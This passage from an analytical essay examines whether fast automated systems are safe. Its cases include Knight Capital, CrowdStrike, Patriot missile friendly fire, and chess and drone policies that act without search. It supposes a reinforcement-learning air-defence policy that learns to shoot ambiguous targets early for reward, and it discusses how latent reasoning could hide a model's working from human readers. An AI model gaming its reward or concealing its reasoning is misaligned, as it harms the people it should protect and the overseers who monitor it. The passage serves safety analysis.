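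The 12 automated test cases missed the fault because they all used a wildcard in the last field, and the stress test missed it because its pattern would match any value. Four releases in March and April then worked normally, which made the company more confident. A separate program, the Content Validator, inspected each new pattern before release, but it was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. CrowdStrike relied on these checks and did not first try the new pattern on a working sensor.

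CrowdStrike distributed the faulty file for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited the insurer Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

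### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file quickly, but a computer had to be running and online to receive the replacement. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, to catch malicious software that also starts early. Many computers therefore loaded the faulty file and crashed again before they could download the replacement.

Some computers recovered after a restart, and CrowdStrike recommended a wired connection because it gets a computer online sooner. On many others, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and encrypted disks could require a recovery key first. Offices with no technician nearby therefore got little help from a quick diagnosis at headquarters.

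CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. About 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

### How fast the harm grew

The two failures had different consequences, but in both a very small calculation was enough to cause harm on a huge scale.

| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| What the program computed | Whether to send another order | Whether an event matched a pattern |
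| What it had authority to do | Trade with the firm's money, with no automatic ceiling on the total | Monitor and block activity from inside the Windows kernel |
| Who could stop it | Knight's staff, by disconnecting the router | CrowdStrike's staff, by withdrawing the file |
| Time before they did | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Harm left afterwards | About $6.65 billion of unwanted positions | Millions of computers, many needing repair by hand |

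A simple program can be hard to diagnose when it runs inside a large, poorly documented system. Power Peg's faulty loop is easy to understand on paper, but Knight's staff had to connect a strange set of positions with a missed server, a reused flag and code that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier. The firm lost more money with each minute they took.

CrowdStrike identified its problem fairly quickly, but the file had spread faster. At an even rate, there would have been about 109,000 crashes a minute. Each machine failed as soon as the sensor tried to use the new pattern, so nobody had time to intervene. Withdrawing the file could prevent further crashes, but only a check before release, or a smaller first release, could have protected the machines that had already received it.

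### Bugs and their cures

These were ordinary bugs, as a defender of the reassurance would say. Power Peg was supposed to stop when it had filled an order, and CrowdStrike's security sensor could not protect computers that would not start. Both programs failed to do what they were designed to do, and neither pursued a goal in an unexpected way.

The defender can also point out that both problems had easy fixes. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's failure. At CrowdStrike, a test with a specific value in each field would have exposed the mismatch months earlier.

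However, both industries already knew about such fixes. The SEC's "market access rule," adopted in November 2010, required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly quoted prices based on data left over from a weekend test, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

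Swalwell told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a faulty update from Symantec, a CrowdStrike competitor, had also crashed computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding a way to restore a working system automatically, and removing code from the kernel.

Staged release would almost certainly have made the 2024 outage much smaller, since the first group of computers would have crashed immediately. But it works well only for faults that appear early. Knight had installed its new code in stages too, which revealed nothing, presumably because the orders that used the flag did not arrive until 1 August. CrowdStrike had also released the sensor containing the mismatch in stages, months before any pattern exposed it.

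A position limit can work even when nobody has foreseen the fault. If Knight had connected its limit to the router, the limit would have stopped the orders whether they came from old code, a typing error or a learned policy. A limit on the firm's total position is also harder to evade than a limit on each order, because a large order split into small ones still adds the same amount to the total.

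A firm's own trading limit is hard to set. A firm that handles a tenth of US share trading needs room for large positions, and a limit high enough for a busy day may still permit a serious loss. But unlike an exchange-wide pause, a firm's own limit can stop one faulty program without halting everyone else's trading.

### What changed afterwards

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software, responded to incidents, and linked financial limits to orders before they reached the market. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to examine their own controls, including those that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

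CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, added a check that stops the sensor from reading beyond the end of the list, and began testing every field with specific values. It also extended staged release to the patterns, which now go first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, then to other customers, who can delay them further. By mid-2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the sensor could also detect repeated crashes and put a computer into safe mode without human help.

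Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that the company's security partners must release updates gradually, to successive groups of computers, and monitor the results. Microsoft has also developed a way for security products to run outside the kernel, but CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* described this as optional for now. CrowdStrike kept its kernel access and argued that attackers operate in the kernel too.

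Meyers acknowledged that these changes leave customers who delay an update without the newest protection. The faster attacks become, the more tempting it will be to shorten the stages again, including for cyber defences that learn their policies.

### Simple reasoning and limited authority

A program that reasons simply can still do a lot of damage. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its unwanted positions. If Power Peg had contained the same fault but the router had stopped once the account reached $2 million, a loss of the same percentage would have been about $140,000, which is small for a large firm. Likewise, if CrowdStrike's code had made the same invalid read in an ordinary application, the application would probably have closed and Windows would have kept running.

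The programs in these imagined versions reason no better or worse than the real ones did, but they do less damage because they have less authority. A program's authority includes whatever it can break when it fails, as well as the actions its designers meant it to take. CrowdStrike never intended its sensor to shut down hospital computers, but an error in the kernel could still do so.

Knight's case also shows why the location of a limit matters. Each customer order was for a fixed number of shares, which should have limited what Power Peg did. But the program relied on its own count to enforce that limit, so the limit failed when the count stopped working. A limit outside the router could have kept working despite the fault.

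These cases don't show whether fast learned policies develop misaligned goals, because people wrote both the router's rule and the sensor's patterns by hand. They do count against the looser reassurance that simple software needs less care. CrowdStrike released the machine-learning models in its sensor in stages, along with the rest of the sensor's code, but it sent the simple patterns to everyone at once.

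## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003, and air defence since

Tighter limits on Knight Capital's router or CrowdStrike's sensor would have prevented most of the damage with little downside. Limits are harder to set in air defence, because a battery that holds its fire may let a missile through. In 1991 an American Patriot battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries made the opposite error, shooting down two allied aircraft and killing three airmen.

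Patriot's software followed rules that people had written, so it resembled the simple, fast programs described in the reassurance, though its task may not have been as simple.

### From detection to launch

A Patriot battery usually has one radar, a control station and eight launchers. An engagement has five steps:

1. The radar detects an object from the pulses that the object reflects.
2. The computer tracks the object by predicting where it will appear next and looking for it there.
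3. The computer classifies the object from its speed, path and other features. The battery also sends a coded signal to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF).
4. The system assigns a launcher to the target.
5. The launcher fires an interceptor, which carries its own radar and adjusts its course as it flies, as MIT Technology Review explained.

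Patriot batteries and their crews have little time to act. The Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 flew at about 1.7 kilometres a second. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow 20 seconds for detecting a launch, during which a missile at that speed would travel about 34 kilometres. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide.

These deadlines are tight for people, but a modern computer can do far more in a second than apply a few rules. Patriot's software was simple mainly because of its age and design.

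In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who studied Patriot as a US Army psychologist, describes two ways of operating it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The difference matters most when operators are confused, distracted or out of time. If they do nothing, semi-automatic mode keeps Patriot from firing at a friendly aircraft, but automatic mode lets it fire at an incoming missile to protect the people below.

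Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use this mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to handle each step.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base never engaged the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to how the software kept time.

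After the radar detected something like a Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the area where the object should appear next, and filtered out everything outside it. If the object appeared inside the gate, this confirmed that it was a Scud, and the battery could fire.

To place the gate, the computer needed the missile's speed and the time. Its clock counted whole tenths of a second, which the software had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could store only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short.

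The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the error had built up over 3.6 million ticks of the clock:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 seconds ≈ 0.3433 seconds

0.3433 seconds × 2,000 metres per second ≈ 687 metres

GAO's figure of 687 metres implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that the audit gives elsewhere for a Scud, the gate would have been about 575 metres out of place. Both distances are far more than half the gate's width, the shift at which the battery would lose a missile.

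| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | about 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | about 250% |

The Army had enough information to work this out beforehand. Israeli crews had recorded the 20 per cent shift after eight hours, and their data reached the Army on 11 February. The error grew in proportion to running time, so the gate would miss its target after about 20 hours. But Army officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long, because the designers had expected batteries to move every few hours.

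They wrote a correction by 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The immediate error was the computer's, and because it displayed no shot, the crew had nothing to approve or veto. The people responsible for the software had made an earlier mistake by not calculating when it would fail. Limiting the system's authority could not have contained this malfunction, because the harm came from not firing.

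An interceptor might also have missed. *Operation Desert Storm* (GAO, 1992) found that the Army's documents did not support its project manager's claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds.

### The Tornado and the F-16

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot worked much better against missiles. Its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

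In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men aboard the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes.

The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a jet descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

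The Tornado also gave no IFF reply, probably because its equipment had lost power in a way that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted signal, but it did not have the codes loaded for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although they may have made no difference if the Tornado's equipment had no power at all.

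The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio, so they knew little about the other aircraft in the area. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they believed a missile was coming straight at them, so waiting seemed dangerous.

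The computer applied its rules correctly but produced the wrong classification, and the crew followed the rules for firing in self-defence. Most of the human error came earlier, when people wrote the broad criteria, planned the flight routes and sent the battery into action without its full equipment.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one. So a person made the final error, though the radar lock prompted it. Other allied pilots had already needed to dodge and make urgent radio calls to get Patriot batteries to break their locks, according to The National Interest's *Fact*.

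Theodore Postol, a physicist and critic of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was no reason to fire at any aircraft because Iraq's air force was grounded. But a ban on firing at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as a missile. Limiting a system's actions helps little if the limit depends on a classification that the same system can get wrong.

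### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready". In effect, a person now had to approve a launch, although the system was designed to fire unless someone vetoed it.

On 2 April a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, and the officer directing a Patriot battalion ordered the launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in that mode.

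The ballistic missile track was false, created, in Hawley's account, by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded instead that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile, according to a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

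The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, people failed to question a false missile track. In Hawley's version, they also misunderstood their own safeguard. Agreement between two batteries is weaker evidence than it seems if they have the same kind of radar and software, because both can make the same mistake.

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much this would have weakened the defence against them. Hawley says there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives.

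### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its engagements were friendly fire, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

Yet the system very rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If we count each sortie as one chance to make an error, two errors make a rate of about 0.005 per cent. This is only a rough measure, since many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The share of friendly fire was high because there were so few real missiles:

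2 friendly aircraft ÷ (2 friendly aircraft + 9 missiles) ≈ 18 per cent

If the same two errors had occurred during an attack by 100 missiles, they would have been about 2 per cent of engagements. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control and improving communication between air-defence systems. It also recommended improving IFF, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises.

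Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. After 1991 the Army trained Patriot officers mainly to counter ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic declined, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A general told Hawley's organisation that the problem of staying alert was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

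Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but in 2017 he still thought their training was too short. He had warned about most of these problems in a 1992 paper.

### USS Gettysburg and the war on Iran

Two decades later, the same kind of accident happened with people making the final decision to fire. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

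Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and anti-ship missiles that night. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had tagged the two jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They then mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile.

The data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship's IFF was also faulty, but the people on watch did not know this, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy later found that the IFF problem involved software and also affected other ships.

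After somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, among other things.

The investigation held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing, though faulty equipment had made his decision harder. People could have stopped the launch by withholding approval, but they were relying on some of the same bad information as the computers.

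The 2026 war on Iran has led to further friendly fire, but it has provided less evidence about automated batteries than the first reports suggested. On 2 March, local time, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to Kuwaiti air defences and reported that all six crew members had survived.

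Later reports, summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, suggested that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles. Central Command had not confirmed these reports, but if they are right, a pilot made the final error.

*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December. The pilot survived. The military was still investigating, so it is too early to say how far people or equipment were at fault. Neither case shows a ground or ship battery misclassifying an aircraft.

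### The case for automatic fire

The case for automation is strongest in a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires many missiles at once to overwhelm a defence. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator who must approve each shot has three seconds per missile. Despite his criticisms, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary here. He also warns that operators can trust a system too little and interfere when they should let it work.

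Automation probably saved lives in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements against ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles harmed coalition forces. Nobody can say how many people would otherwise have died, because some of the missiles might have landed on empty ground.

The deaths at Dhahran are also an argument for automation that works. Twenty-eight people died there after a Patriot battery failed to fire, while Patriot's friendly fire killed three in 2003. Judging these systems only by the aircraft they shoot down leaves out the deaths that can follow when they don't fire.

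But an armed force can use automatic fire against a saturation attack without leaving it on all the time. The harder case is when enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the same sky. The Gettysburg faced that situation, and the Defense Science Board expected it to become more common.

### Is classifying a target a simple task?

The calculation can be very simple, with a computer comparing a few measurements to a stored description. Some threats are easy to identify. Chierici (2025) points out in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity* that a missile travelling at more than five times the speed of sound produces very different data from a civilian airliner.

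A descending jet and an anti-radiation missile are harder to tell apart. The missing IFF reply could mean an enemy or a broken transponder. To tell which, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know where friendly aircraft were flying, which missiles Iraq had, and whether their own equipment was working, none of which was in the radar track.

The decision to fire also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that *p* is the probability that an object is a missile, and that an interceptor always hits. If we count only lives, firing is better when:

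*p* × deaths if the missile gets through > (1 − *p*) × deaths if the object is friendly

If failing to fire at a missile leads to 28 deaths, as at Dhahran, and firing at a friendly aircraft leads to two, as with the Tornado, then firing results in fewer expected deaths whenever *p* is above about 7 per cent. This crude calculation helps explain why the Army taught crews to fire early.

The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles, by contrast, favours holding fire. With 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, there were about 4,600 friendly flights for every missile. For the probability that a track was a missile to reach 7 per cent, the radar and IFF evidence would have to be more than 300 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If missiles and friendly aircraft were equally common, much weaker evidence would be enough, so a radar track that justifies firing in one battle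 may not justify it in another.

A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, but a person or a system has to estimate the numbers, which change during a battle. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they cannot reliably handle ambiguous situations like these. People can handle them better if they have time and information, but people also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of another American cruiser, USS Vincennes, misread radar data and shot down an Iranian airliner.

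Patriot therefore fits the reassurance's description of a fast system with simple reasoning. But its rules were too simple for the task, which contributed to the deaths. This also gives armed forces a reason to want software that can take more into account.

### Learned models in air defence

Publicly described work on learned models in air defence consists mostly of studies and exercises. The nearest example in real use is Project Maven, in which the US military used algorithms to classify objects in drone images from Iraq and Syria. Chierici mentions Maven as an aid to recognising ground targets, so it is not evidence that a learned model classifies aircraft or missiles for a battery.

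AI for battle management, which means deciding what each unit should do, has been tested in wargames. In one US Air Force exercise, officers fought a simulated conflict with and without an AI system that suggested targets and new tasks for their forces. According to Chierici, officers with the AI produced three times as many workable solutions in the same time and made about as many errors as those without it. The officers still chose what to do. The exercise did not test how well they would choose under fire, with an enemy feeding the system false data.

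In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Naval Postgraduate School students Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) studied the whole sequence from detection to firing. They simulated people making the decisions under low stress, AI helping them under moderate stress, and full automation under high stress. This was research rather than a plan to field a weapon, but it follows the usual reasoning that people should hand more decisions to machines as time runs out.

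Assigning interceptors is an attractive job for a learned policy because it involves planning ahead. Suppose a battery has ten interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of hitting, and five missiles are approaching. If it fires two at each, an average of 0.2 missiles will get through. But if five more missiles follow, the battery will have no interceptors left and all five will get through, for an average total of 5.2. Firing one interceptor at each of the ten missiles would let through an average of two, so the best choice depends on what the enemy is likely to do next.

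None of this work shows a learned model deciding whether a Patriot battery or a cruiser fires. This is only weak evidence that no such model is in service, because armed forces keep many details secret, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. The assumption that fast systems will stay simple is therefore doubtful in air defence, but the public evidence does not refute it.

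Learned models would have their own problems. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, warn about faulty or outdated training data and about AI systems that disagree during an attack. A month of war in 2003 also provided only nine ballistic missile engagements to learn from, so developers would have to rely heavily on tests and simulations, which may not resemble the next war.

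A learned classifier could make the Tornado mistake without being misaligned, if an aircraft were unlike those in its training data. A policy that learned when to fire could fail differently. Suppose developers trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulation and rewarded it for every missile it destroyed. If friendly aircraft rarely appeared in the simulation, the policy might learn to shoot early at any ambiguous target, because this earned a high score.

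Once deployed, such a policy could competently shoot down friendly aircraft its designers wanted it to protect. This would be emergent misalignment, even though the policy was only allowed to launch interceptors. People could read the rule that misidentified the Tornado and see that it was too broad, but the same fault would be much harder to spot in a neural network.

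## How much a system can work out without stopping to think

People wrote the rules behind Knight's router, CrowdStrike's patterns and Patriot's classifications, so those failures are weak evidence of how sophisticated a fast system could be. Steps 1 and 2 of the reassurance are that a short decision time allows only a little computation, and that a little computation means simple reasoning. We can test both steps against the learned policies that researchers have since built for chess, drone racing, maths and web browsing, which answer almost at once.

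### Moving the work to design time

A chess program normally chooses a move by search. It tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and compares the positions it reaches. All this takes time during the game, but developers can do much of the searching beforehand:

1. A slow program searches a large number of positions and records how good each move is.
2. Training adjusts a neural network until its estimates are close to those records.
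3. During a game, the network takes in the position and produces an estimate in a single pass through its layers, without searching.

This is a form of distillation, which can also pass on traits that the developers never meant to copy.

Reinforcement learning gets a similar result without a teacher, even when the reward for an action comes several seconds later. The trained policy can choose that action immediately, without working out why it leads to the reward.

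### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search program's skill a neural network could learn. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to produce them.

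They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. It had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest estimate. It never examines the opponent's replies. This took 57 milliseconds per position on average, while Stockfish needed about 1.5 seconds to evaluate the same moves.

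The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also found every move in the solution to 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. It could not have done this by remembering positions, because only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

Search still made a large difference when the programs played one another. Ruoss and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, both with and without search.

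| Program | Search during the game | Tournament rating | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 57 ms |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 4 ms |
| Leela, 400 search steps | Yes | 2858 | 116 ms |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 1,525 ms |

Chess ratings translate into expected scores. At a gap of 412 points, the transformer should take about 9 per cent of the points in a match against Stockfish, its own teacher. Leela without search should take about 4 per cent against Leela with search. (These ratings come from a tournament among programs, so they are not comparable with the 2895 against people.)

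The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. If several moves all looked certain to win, it did not favor the quickest. It also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. The program that played online therefore had a little help from search, though only in games that were already almost won.

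Later networks are better. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024) gave examples of their network finding long-term plans and recognising a "fortress", a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. Search programs often misjudge fortresses because looking a few moves further ahead does not show that the attack will never succeed. A more recent Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level from a single pass, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It won all five games against a human rated above 2100, but that rating is well below grandmaster level, so its results on thousands of puzzles are better evidence.

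The strongest chess programs still search through possible moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, the strongest program in 2025, as relying on classical search with help from a small neural network.

Chess is good evidence against step 2, because a program that never looks ahead during the game can beat almost every human player, even though chess rewards looking ahead. But chess has fixed rules and a nearly perfect teacher for the program to learn from, and no such teacher exists for markets or battles.

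### A racing drone

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that learned to race without a teacher to copy. Swift raced three human champions round a course of seven gates at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour.

Swift's policy is tiny, with about 21,000 parameters compared with 270 million in the chess transformer. It takes in 31 numbers, which describe the drone's position, speed and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the policy's last command. These pass through two layers of 128 units each. The four outputs are the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes. Other software, including a larger network that finds the gates in the camera images, works out where the drone is.

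Position estimates arrived 100 times a second and the policy took 8 milliseconds to respond, just fast enough to keep up. The total delay from sensing to acting was about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about one metre in 40 milliseconds and six metres in 220.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with a reward that had four parts:

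reward = progress towards the next gate + keeping the gate in view + smooth commands − penalty for crashing

The progress term was proportional to how much closer the drone had come to the gate since the previous step. Training used 100 million simulated steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used it to make the simulation more realistic, and trained for another 20 million steps.

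Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It gained most at the start and in tight turns. In the hardest manoeuvre, a descending half-loop through two gates, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to optimise over a longer stretch of the course, whereas people plan about one gate ahead. If so, Swift made better long-term choices than the pilots, even with no time to plan, because training had already rewarded those choices.

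Swift's policy had also learned responses for many positions the drone might drift into. This matters because a stored path helps only while the drone stays close to it. In simulation, the researchers compared the policy with a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. The controller had the best lap time under ideal conditions, but only Swift's policy could complete a lap with realistic errors in sensing and aerodynamics.

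Swift had no information about its opponent, so it could not slow down to protect a lead, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. The human pilots could recover from a crash, but the researchers had not trained Swift to do so. A change in lighting could also disrupt its gate detector.

A defender of the reassurance could fairly cite Swift. It had tight limits on its computation per decision, its permitted actions and its objective, and it showed no sign of pursuing anything except a fast lap. But someone who knew only that it had 21,000 parameters and a few milliseconds per decision would probably not have expected it to beat a world champion.

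### Why one pass has limits

Although training can store so much, search still adds hundreds of rating points in chess, partly because some calculations have to happen in order. A program must work out the opponent's reply before it can evaluate its own answer to it.

Serial depth measures how much a system can work out without stopping to think. It is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. For example, a machine can add eight numbers by adding four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of the results, then the final pair. This takes seven additions but has a serial depth of three. More processors can do more additions at once, but they cannot reduce the depth below three.

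In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind show how to count the steps in a neural network. One of their examples has a single input, two layers of four units and a single output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a number in each unit and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps.
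- The second layer multiplies (one step), adds four numbers in each unit (two steps) and applies the function (one step), which makes four.
- The output multiplies (one step) and adds four numbers (two steps), which makes three.

The total is nine steps, however many units work side by side. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the same method gives 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, because the same calculation might be arranged to take fewer steps.

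A language model gets round this limit by writing. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new pass can use all the tokens written so far. A 30-token chain of thought therefore lets about 30 passes build on one another. People can also read this text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "opaque serial depth" to mean the length of the longest chain of steps between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens.

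If some widely believed conjectures in the theory of computation are true, certain problems cannot be solved in a small number of successive steps, even with a very large number of processors working at once. Planning a long series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain is one of these problems. The result concerns what happens as problems grow, so we cannot use it to determine how complicated a plan would have to be before a network with several thousand steps could not work it out. But it is a good reason to expect some such limit.

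A big enough table of stored answers would avoid the limit, since looking up an answer takes few steps. But the number of entries grows exponentially with the length of the input, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by restricting the size of the calculation. Chess positions with seven or fewer pieces are few enough that perfect tables for them have been built. Design-time work can therefore replace long chains of reasoning in situations that training covers well enough, but it helps much less with a long problem that is really new.

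Redwood Research, in *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length of text + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up, and the width is the number of values each layer keeps per token. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the text length adds only 60 steps, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

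Developers have made models much more capable without increasing this depth much. Redwood Research found no open-source chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown little in recent years. Models do most of the extra reasoning by writing longer text.

Latent reasoning could change that. Some experimental designs use it to feed a model's internal numbers straight back into the model instead of turning them into words. If the 60-layer model did this 1,000 times before answering, its opaque depth would be about 5.2 million. Redwood Research notes that people can learn less from the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than from those of earlier models, and that a deeper design may be part of the reason, although the cause is unclear. Latent reasoning would make a model's reasoning harder to read, but it would still take time because the passes have to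 follow one another.

### Maths problems without written working

Counting steps gives a ceiling on what a model can do in one pass. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) measured how much models actually do by giving them fairly easy competition maths problems and making them answer immediately, with no chain of thought.

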